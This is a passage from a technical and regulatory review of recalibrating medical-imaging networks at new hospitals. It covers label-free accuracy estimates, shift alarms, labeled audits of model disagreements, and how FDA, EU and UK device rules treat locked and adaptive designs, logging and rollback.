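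The researchers tested the method on real changes of site or scanner and on many artificial distortions. The table gives the average error in the estimated Dice score, in percentage points, over both kinds of shift.

| Task | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, MRI slices | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Prostate and brain lesions, 3D MRI | 16.1 | 7.7 |

In classification, the average error in estimated accuracy fell from 4.9 to 3.1 points over three tasks. One task was recognizing skin lesions in collections from seven other sources, and the other two used everyday photographs. Estimates were much less accurate when the mix of classes changed drastically. On a test set containing only the two rarest classes of photograph, they were off by an average of 27.0 points without separate corrections for each class and 21.7 points with them.

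The heart scans came from M&Ms, where recalibration raised Dice by 4.9 points in one study and lowered it by 9.4 in another. An estimate that is off by 3.4 points on average would probably reveal the drop, but a hospital could easily miss the gain. Comparing two models also requires two estimates. Their errors may partly cancel if both are too optimistic, but recalibration could change confidence so that only one estimate is too optimistic. Li and colleagues didn't test recalibrated networks. They recommend checking a small labeled sample when the shift is severe, because the corrections may no longer apply.

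### Agreement and stability

Another approach is to train two networks on the same data, with different random starting points, and measure how often they disagree at the new site. Under certain conditions, the disagreement rate equals their average error rate. The method fails when both networks make the same mistakes, which is likely if the new scanner affects them in the same way.

Lee and colleagues tested this method and others on networks adapted by Tent and five related methods. Their method, AETTA, needs only one network. It passes each image through the network several times with random parts of it switched off and counts how often the prediction changes. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

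| Photographs | Average confidence | Disagreement between networks | AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.4 | 18.5 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 25.4 | 44.9 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 21.7 | 65.4 | 9.6 |

Garg and colleagues found much smaller errors for the disagreement method, between 6 and 10 points, on corrupted versions of the same three collections. This may be because their networks hadn't adapted to the new images, although other differences between the studies may also have contributed. A check that works on a model before adaptation may therefore fail afterward.

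AETTA can be misleading in screening because it treats uneven predictions as a sign of failure. It multiplies the disagreement rate by $(E/E_{\max})^{-3}$, where $E$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and $E_{\max}$ is its value when all classes are equally common. In the example with 5% prevalence, the source-only model correctly calls most patients healthy and flags only 7%. If its average probabilities match these shares, the multiplier is about 20. The recalibrated model flags 45%, mostly by mistake, but its multiplier is almost 1, so AETTA could rate this worse model as more accurate.

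In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) tested whether stability could rank networks recalibrated with AdaBN. The networks outlined mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, in electron microscope images of brain and nerve tissue. The researchers added noise to each image and measured how much of the outline stayed the same, giving more weight to confident pixels. The rank correlations imply that stability put 78% to 87% of pairs of networks in the right order on three datasets and about 70% on a fourth, compared with 50% for guessing.

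This test comes closest to the hospital's question, but it only ranked different recalibrated networks against one another. A recalibrated network and its source-only version may be much closer in accuracy and so harder to rank. Stability scores also don't reveal consistent mistakes. On the fourth dataset, several networks consistently outlined structures that weren't mitochondria. Networks that marked everything or nothing also got high stability scores.

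Stability also worked well on patient scans. On dental CT from an institution that hadn't supplied training data, ranking eight networks by stability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by true Dice score, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 1.00. However, none of these networks had been recalibrated.

### Checking an outline in reverse

Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, developed a check for individual outlines. The software trains a second program on the new scan alone, treating the network's outline of that scan as correct. The second program then outlines the same organs in older scans that experts have labeled. If it does well on at least one of them, the network's outline was probably good, so the software uses the best score as its estimate of that outline's quality.

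The test used whole-body MRI of 35 healthy volunteers with 15 labeled structures. The best version of the second program stretches the new scan to match each older one and applies the same stretch to its outline, rather than learning from pixels. Its estimates differed from the true Dice score by an average of 5 to 7 points for three segmentation methods, with correlations above 0.95. A small convolutional network trained on the single scan had average errors above 20 points and often failed on small organs.

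The bladder results showed a weakness in the idea. The bladder is very bright on one of the MRI sequences, so the second program could learn from even a poor outline and still outline the bladder well on other scans. In a test with another version of the second program, estimates of boundary distance were also almost unrelated to the true values. This matters because recalibration made the boundaries worse on prostate scans even though it improved overlap.

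All the scans came from one study, so the test didn't involve a new hospital. With a new scanner, the second program has to work on images from a different machine, so even a perfect outline might get a low score. This problem would affect both models' outlines of the same scan, so the comparison between them may be more reliable than either score. *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (2025) estimates segmentation scores with UniverSeg, a network that can outline a new structure from a few labeled examples. The paper reports a high correlation between the estimated and true scores on six medical datasets.

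### Shift tests and alarms

A hospital can also test whether its scans differ from the training scans. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) describes three such tests for retinal photographs and tissue slides. The first trains a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart and checks whether it does better than chance on images left out of its training. The second measures the distance between the two sets in a space of learned features. The third compares the distributions of the diagnostic model's outputs on the two sets.

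These tests can reveal an unexpected change in patients or equipment, but a hospital that has just bought a scanner already knows that its images have changed. A detected shift may also be harmless. In the 5% prevalence example, the source-only model is still right on 97.7% of patients, but its outputs differ greatly from those in training because fewer patients are ill, with a largest gap of 0.43 between the two cumulative distributions. Recalibration reduces this gap to 0.17 but lowers accuracy to about 60%, so choosing the model with the smaller shift would mean choosing the less accurate one.

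*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes software that monitors the error rate more directly. The software takes the share of new images on which the adapted model is uncertain and subtracts the share of training-site images on which it was uncertain but correct. If these shares are 30% and 8%, for example, the model must be wrong on at least about 22% of the new images. The software raises an alarm when this lower limit, after allowing for sampling error, exceeds the training-site error rate by a chosen margin.

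In tests with Tent and three other methods, the alarm went off within 25 batches on heavily corrupted photographs and did not go off on ordinary ones. It also went off for a version of Tent that had begun to assign every image to one class. The researchers capped the probability of a false alarm at 20%, but that limit holds only if uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones about as well at the new site as before, which nobody can verify without labels. The alarm may never go off for a model that is confident in its wrong answers.

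The alarm also compares the adapted model's performance at the new site with the model's performance at the training site, rather than with the source-only model's performance at the new site. If accuracy falls from 95% at the training site to 70% at a new hospital and recalibration raises it to 80%, the alarm should still sound, even though recalibration has helped.

### Labeling the disagreements

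The hospital can check whether recalibration improved accuracy by having experts label a small number of scans, without assuming what kind of shift has occurred. In a yes-or-no task, they need to label only the scans on which the two models disagree, because exactly one model is right on each of them. Suppose experts label the 80 disagreements among the 1,000 scans and find the recalibrated model right on 50 and the source-only model right on 30. Recalibration has then produced a net gain of 20 correct answers, or 2 percentage points of accuracy.

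If $b$ is the number of disagreements on which the recalibrated model is right, $c$ the number on which the source-only model is right and $N$ the number of scans, the gain and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Here the standard error is 0.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. The audit favours recalibration, but the true gain could be very small. If experts labeled only 40 of the disagreements and found the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 4.4 points, and the audit wouldn't show whether recalibration helps. Labeling 80 scans at random would be much less efficient, because only about six would be disagreements.

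These figures assume that each patient has one scan and that the experts are right. If the experts mislabel a tenth of the disagreements at random, the measured gain will on average be a fifth too small. The experts shouldn't know which model gave which answer.

The audit compares the models but doesn't show that either is good enough to use, since both could be wrong on the other 920 scans. The hospital should also label a random sample of those. If both models are right on all 60 scans in such a sample, they are probably both wrong on less than 5% of the 920.

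Segmentation takes more work to check, because both models' outlines can be partly wrong. Experts would have to outline a random sample of scans and compare the models' Dice scores on them. If the difference in Dice score has a standard deviation of 10 points across patients, a sample of 25 patients gives a standard error of 2 points for the average difference. Labeling only the scans on which the models' outlines differ most would reveal serious failures but wouldn't measure the average gain.

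Rare diseases are the hardest case. At a prevalence of 1%, the 1,000 scans include about ten patients with the disease. Suppose the models disagree on four of them, and the source-only model is right each time. The recalibrated model could still be right on 50 of the 80 disagreements by avoiding false alarms in healthy people. Its accuracy would be 2 percentage points higher, but it would detect four fewer of the ten diseased patients. Even this loss could be due to chance. If the models were equally good at finding the disease, all four disagreements would favor the same model in one audit out of eight.

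To include about 100 diseased patients, the hospital would need 10,000 scans, and experts would have to label about 800 disagreements. It would be cheaper to run both models on the same scanner's past scans of patients whose disease was confirmed by biopsy or later follow-up. The target statistics should still come from an ordinary cohort. Confirmed cases may be easier to detect than average, since they exclude patients whose disease nobody has found.

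## The record of clinical use and the rules for devices that adapt on site

A labeled audit can show whether recalibration improved a model at one hospital. Using the recalibrated model on patients also raises a legal question, because its results differ from those of the version that the manufacturer tested and a regulator reviewed.

### What is known about clinical use

Researchers ran the hospital tests described so far on existing scans, and they don't report that any doctor used a recalibrated result to treat a patient. BEN, which separates the brain from surrounding tissue on MRI, is research software. A clinical device, by contrast, has a stated medical purpose, which its manufacturer has to support with evidence.

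The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, noted that the AI software the agency had cleared typically contained only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after sale unless the manufacturer updates them. *To Be or Not to Be That Is the Question*, a commentary from the same year by the law firm Akin Gump, gives two examples, software that detects diabetic eye disease and software that alerts doctors to a possible stroke. To the firm's knowledge, the FDA had not yet cleared any device that kept learning. Both statements are seven years old, and neither rules out a device that someone calibrates once at installation.

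Manufacturers have since begun to submit devices with plans for changing them later. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) illustrates such plans with six hypothetical devices. Most of the planned changes involve retraining on new data, and none involves recomputing normalization statistics.

This is only weak evidence that no clinical device uses recalibration, so it is unclear whether any hospital uses it in routine care. FDA recommends that public summaries describe planned changes, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. A product might also compute new statistics on every scan, as a default nnU-Net model does, without anyone calling it adaptation.

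### Three designs

How the rules apply depends on when the statistics change. In a per-scan design, the software applies the same calculation to every scan, using only that scan's statistics, as UNISELF does for multiple sclerosis. In an installation design, an engineer computes target statistics from a cohort at the new site and then freezes them, as in AdaBN. An updating design keeps a running average that changes as patients arrive.

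| Design | Does the same scan always give the same output? | What changes after release |
|---|---|---|
| Per-scan | Yes, if the software prepares it the same way | Nothing |
| Installation | Yes at one site, until the next calibration | One set of statistics per scanner |
| Updating | No | Statistics change with every batch |

The installation design can produce different results for the same scan if the patient changes hospitals. In the earlier example, a lesion at hospital A has a response of 14 and a normalized value of 2. If the patient takes the scan to hospital B, the software there normalizes the same response to (14 − 19)/3 = −1.7, well below average tissue. To prevent this, the software should choose statistics by the scanner named in the image file, not by the hospital where it runs. It should also reject scans from any scanner for which it has no statistics.

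### Which designs are locked

The FDA defines an algorithm as locked if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input can give a different output after an update. These definitions don't mention normalization statistics, so applying them to recalibration requires interpretation.

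The per-scan design appears to be locked, since the definition concerns inputs and outputs. The means and variances inside the network differ from scan to scan, which could be seen as adapting to each patient, but so do the responses inside any network. To be locked, the software does have to crop each scan and place the patches the same way every time.

The installation design is locked between calibrations. FDA gives static lookup tables as an example of a locked algorithm, and a frozen list of statistics for each scanner is such a table. But adding an entry for a new scanner changes the table, which raises the question of whether the manufacturer has modified the device.

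The updating design doesn't fit the definition of a locked algorithm, because its output changes with use. The definition excludes any such change, whether or not it counts as learning, so it seems weak for a manufacturer to argue that nothing is being learned because all the weights stay fixed. Wu and Johnson also describe the statistics as the product of a second training procedure, which suggests that updating them is a form of learning.

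Per-batch recalibration is harder to classify because the same batch always gives the same results, but the result for one patient's scan depends on the other scans in the batch. The software is therefore locked if the input is the whole batch, but not if the input is a single scan. Treating the single scan as the input makes more sense for a device that reports on individual patients.

### Change control plans in the United States

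A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorizes the plan, can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

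The three parts of a plan list the specific changes, describe how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, but the manufacturer must follow a plan once the agency authorizes it. Under the 2024 text, a device that departs from its plan would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell and allows the agency to seize it.

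The rules can be read two ways on whether calibration at installation needs a plan. On the first reading, the calibration procedure is part of the product the agency reviewed, so a hospital that follows the instructions is using the device, and the recomputed statistics are settings. On the second, each calibration creates a modified device, because the network gives results that nobody had reviewed.

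The second reading is safer, because changes as large as those on the Camelyon17 slides could clearly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can also ask the agency for feedback on its plan before applying.

Adding recalibration to a device already on sale would probably require a review, even though the resulting design is locked, because switching from stored statistics to per-scan statistics would change the output for nearly every patient.

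### Does recalibration fit such a plan?

FDA's list of changes that may be suitable for a plan includes support for new makes and models of imaging equipment, which matches the purpose of recalibration. The list also includes transforming a device's inputs, for example "through data normalizations". That phrase is the closest the list comes to naming the method, but it seems to refer to images before they enter the network, whereas recalibration changes layers inside it.

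Other parts of the guidance support a broader reading. In an appendix, the agency asks manufacturers which parts of the software they plan to modify, such as a limited set of coefficients. It then asks whether modifying each part requires retraining, so it seems to expect that some plans will change a model without retraining it.

Every plan also has to state whether changes will be uniform, with all customers getting the same new version, or local, meaning they can differ between hospitals or patients. Site-specific recalibration is local, so the manufacturer would have to explain what justifies it, such as a scanner model that was absent from the training data. The plan should also state how often updates are expected. FDA describes a device that changes once a year or less as primarily locked, which would fit a device calibrated at installation and occasionally recalibrated.

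The agency also distinguishes automatic changes, which software makes alone, from manual ones, which require human review or action. An engineer who checks a cohort and approves its statistics makes a manual change. Updating the statistics with a running average is an automatic change unless someone approves each new set of values. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and it suggests guardrails that limit how far they can go.

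Good limits on changes to normalization statistics are difficult to set. Suppose the software may move a channel's mean by at most 0.1 standard deviations per update. Thirty updates in the same direction could then move the mean by three standard deviations without breaking the limit. A manufacturer would therefore also need to limit the mean's total distance from its last validated value.

Even a limit on the total distance could miss a harmful change. In the prevalence example, a shift of only 0.8 of the stored standard deviation caused hundreds of false alarms, and a limit of one standard deviation would allow it. A limit of half a standard deviation would stop it, but would also block the correction for a scanner that adds 4 to every response. When the limit is exceeded, the software could freeze the statistics and request a new calibration, leaving the decision to someone who knows whether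 the scanner or the patients have changed.

A plan must also keep the device within its intended use. Suppose a device is authorized only for adults, and its plan covers new CT scanners. The plan wouldn't allow a children's hospital to recalibrate the device for its patients, although the software could compute statistics from children's scans without any sign of a problem.

In one hypothetical example in the guidance, a manufacturer has software that recommends ventilator settings and retrains it for a group of patients at particular sites. It tests the new version against patient outcomes, installs it only at those sites and tells users how it accounts for local experience and prevalence. In a variant, the manufacturer can't obtain the reference standard named in its plan and uses a different one, so it needs a new review even though the plan listed the change. Likewise, a manufacturer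 that promised to check each calibration against biopsies could not switch to radiologists' opinions without another review by the agency.

### Validation still needs labels

Computing target statistics doesn't require labels, but labels are needed to show that the statistics work. FDA recommends testing each modified version against both the original device and the most recent version, with acceptance criteria set in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not implement the change. For recalibration, this means keeping the old statistics at any site where the new ones don't meet the criteria.

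A manufacturer might argue that it needs to validate the calibration procedure only once. It could calibrate the network at ten hospitals that supplied no training scans, test it there on labeled cases, and then use the same procedure elsewhere without further labels. The guidance partly supports this argument because it allows more comprehensive testing to justify a broader set of changes.

But testing at ten hospitals can't establish that the procedure is reliable everywhere. Even if the ten were a random sample and accuracy improved at all of them, it could still fail to improve at up to 26% of hospitals (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Results also differed widely between sites in the cross-hospital tests. A small labeled test at each hospital would therefore still be valuable, whether or not the agency requires one.

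The rules on test data are also hard to apply to local calibration. FDA defines training data as data used to build a model, including its weights, connections and components. Calibration scans arguably meet that definition, even without labels. If so, the test patients must be different people from the calibration patients. FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, but one hospital's statistics can only be tested meaningfully on that hospital's scans. The ten-hospital study would meet this recommendation for the procedure as a whole, with separate patients for calibration and testing at each site.

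In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It plans to finalize the guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, Taylor (2026) reported in October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### The European Union

Under the EU's medical device regulation (MDR), an independent organization called a notified body assesses most devices of moderate or high risk before sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need this assessment.

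The MDR and the AI Act can both require a new assessment after a change, but they use different tests. The MDCG (2025), a group that represents the national device authorities, published guidance in June 2025 on how the two laws interact. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a commentary on that guidance, stresses that a "substantial modification" under the AI Act isn't automatically a significant change under the MDR. A manufacturer therefore has to check each calibration against both laws.

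Under the AI Act, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the manufacturer specified them clearly in the original technical documentation and the initial assessment covered them. A design that computes the statistics at installation could qualify if the documentation describes how to choose the cohort, compute the statistics and test the result. A design that keeps updating the statistics could also qualify, but the manufacturer would have to describe in advance every range of values they may reach.

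It is debatable whether recalibration makes a network a learning system, since its weights stay fixed. The answer may not matter much for a planned calibration, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a substantial modification as one that the initial assessment didn't foresee. A calibration that the assessment covered would therefore fall outside the definition. A hospital's unplanned recalibration could be a substantial modification if it affected the device's compliance with the Act.

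The 2024 text also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. An ordinary running average has no direct feedback loop, because it is calculated from the scans and not the network's predictions. The class-balanced and channel-selective methods use predictions to choose their statistics, so an error could affect the next calculation. These methods would be harder to defend under this rule if they updated continuously.

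A hospital that changes a device on its own takes on some of the manufacturer's duties. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a case in which a user alters a local model beyond the limits of the manufacturer's plan. Under the MDR, a hospital that develops a machine-learning device for its own use must determine whether a change is significant and carry out a new conformity assessment before using the device on patients. That assessment would take much longer than recomputing the statistics, which an engineer with access to the weights could do in an afternoon.

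The AI Act's requirements for medical devices don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Older summaries, including OpenRegulatory's, give August 2027.

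In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the EU AI Act where most of its rules wouldn't apply directly. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and the Parliament decided against this in May 2026. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses the industry's disappointment, since manufacturers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through the existing device rules alone.

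The Commission's proposal would also change the MDR. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), notified bodies would have to distinguish changes that need prior approval from those that don't, and could agree on a predetermined change control plan with a manufacturer. This would bring the MDR closer to the American system and give calibration at installation a clearer regulatory route.

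### Britain and Canada

The British regulator, the MHRA, developed principles for change control plans with Health Canada and the FDA. MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning enabled medical devices* recommends that a plan be "focused and bounded". The plan should cover specific changes within the device's original purpose and include ways to test them and to detect and reverse a failed change. The principles are not detailed rules, and this principle doesn't mention normalization statistics.

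The principle seems to favour the installation design, because the manufacturer can state exactly which values will change, test the result and restore the old values if the test fails. An updating design with strict limits is arguably also bounded, but the manufacturer would need a way to detect failure while the statistics keep changing. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is also working on common guidance and published a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, in April 2026.

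### What each design would have to test

A per-scan design needs most of its testing before release. The manufacturer should compare it with using stored statistics on scanners that weren't used in training and report the results separately for patients with little and extensive disease. It should also crop the same scans differently and shift the patches to see how much the results change.

An installation design needs a check of the cohort and then a labeled test on other patients. FDA asks how a manufacturer will make sure that a gain in sensitivity doesn't come with an unacceptable loss of specificity, or the reverse. In the 5% prevalence example, recalibration would have passed a test that measured only sensitivity, despite the false alarms.

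A design that keeps updating is the hardest to validate because each update produces a new version. Repeating the earlier audit every day would take 1,000 new scans a day and about 51,000 labels a year, compared with 140 labels a year for a site that calibrated annually.

Testing the extreme values that the guardrails allow wouldn't solve this problem, because a ResNet-50 has 53,120 statistics, and setting each to its upper or lower limit would give 2^53,120 combinations. Regularly testing the network on a fixed set of labeled scans would be more practical, but only if the scanner hasn't changed. After a change, statistics that are correct for the new scans would give wrong results on the old ones.

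A manufacturer could avoid much of this difficulty by having the device compute new statistics in the background without using them. After enough scans, an engineer would test the new values on labeled cases and decide whether to install them. The device would adapt to equipment changes more slowly, but it would in effect be calibrated at installation and recalibrated on a schedule.

### Logging and rollback

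As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The FDA asks manufacturers how users will see version information when they review a result. The software version isn't enough to identify a recalibrated model, because two hospitals can run the same software with different batch-normalization statistics.

With a per-scan design, an auditor can reproduce a result from the scan, the software version and a record of how the software prepared the image. An installation design also needs to record an identifier for the set of statistics, the scanner, the dates of use, the list of calibration patients and who approved the set. An updating design should save the statistics themselves with every result. For a ResNet-50 producing 50,000 results a year, they would take up only about 10 gigabytes a year.

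The log should also record which scans contributed to each update. FDA asks what controls will stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect a model's performance. If the model updates on site, the hospital needs to control who can send scans to the software and be able to trace a suspicious change to its source.

Rolling back to earlier statistics is technically simple, but the old values may no longer be safe. If a hospital replaces its scanner, recalibrates and then finds that the new statistics perform badly, the previous set was measured on a machine it no longer has. The hospital may have to stop using the software until a new calibration passes. Its plan should therefore specify the scanner and protocol for which each saved set is valid.

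With a per-scan design, rollback means returning to an earlier software version, possibly one with stored statistics. That version needs to have passed a test on the hospital's current scanner. An updating design also needs a way to stop further updates, or the restored values could drift in the same direction again.

Restoring the statistics also doesn't correct results that doctors have already received. If a faulty calibration was in use for two weeks, the hospital can use the log to find the affected patients and rerun their scans. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data after an update and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. A missed tumour would clearly warrant contacting the patient's doctor. The hospital would have to decide in advance how large a change in a lesion's measured volume would also warrant it.
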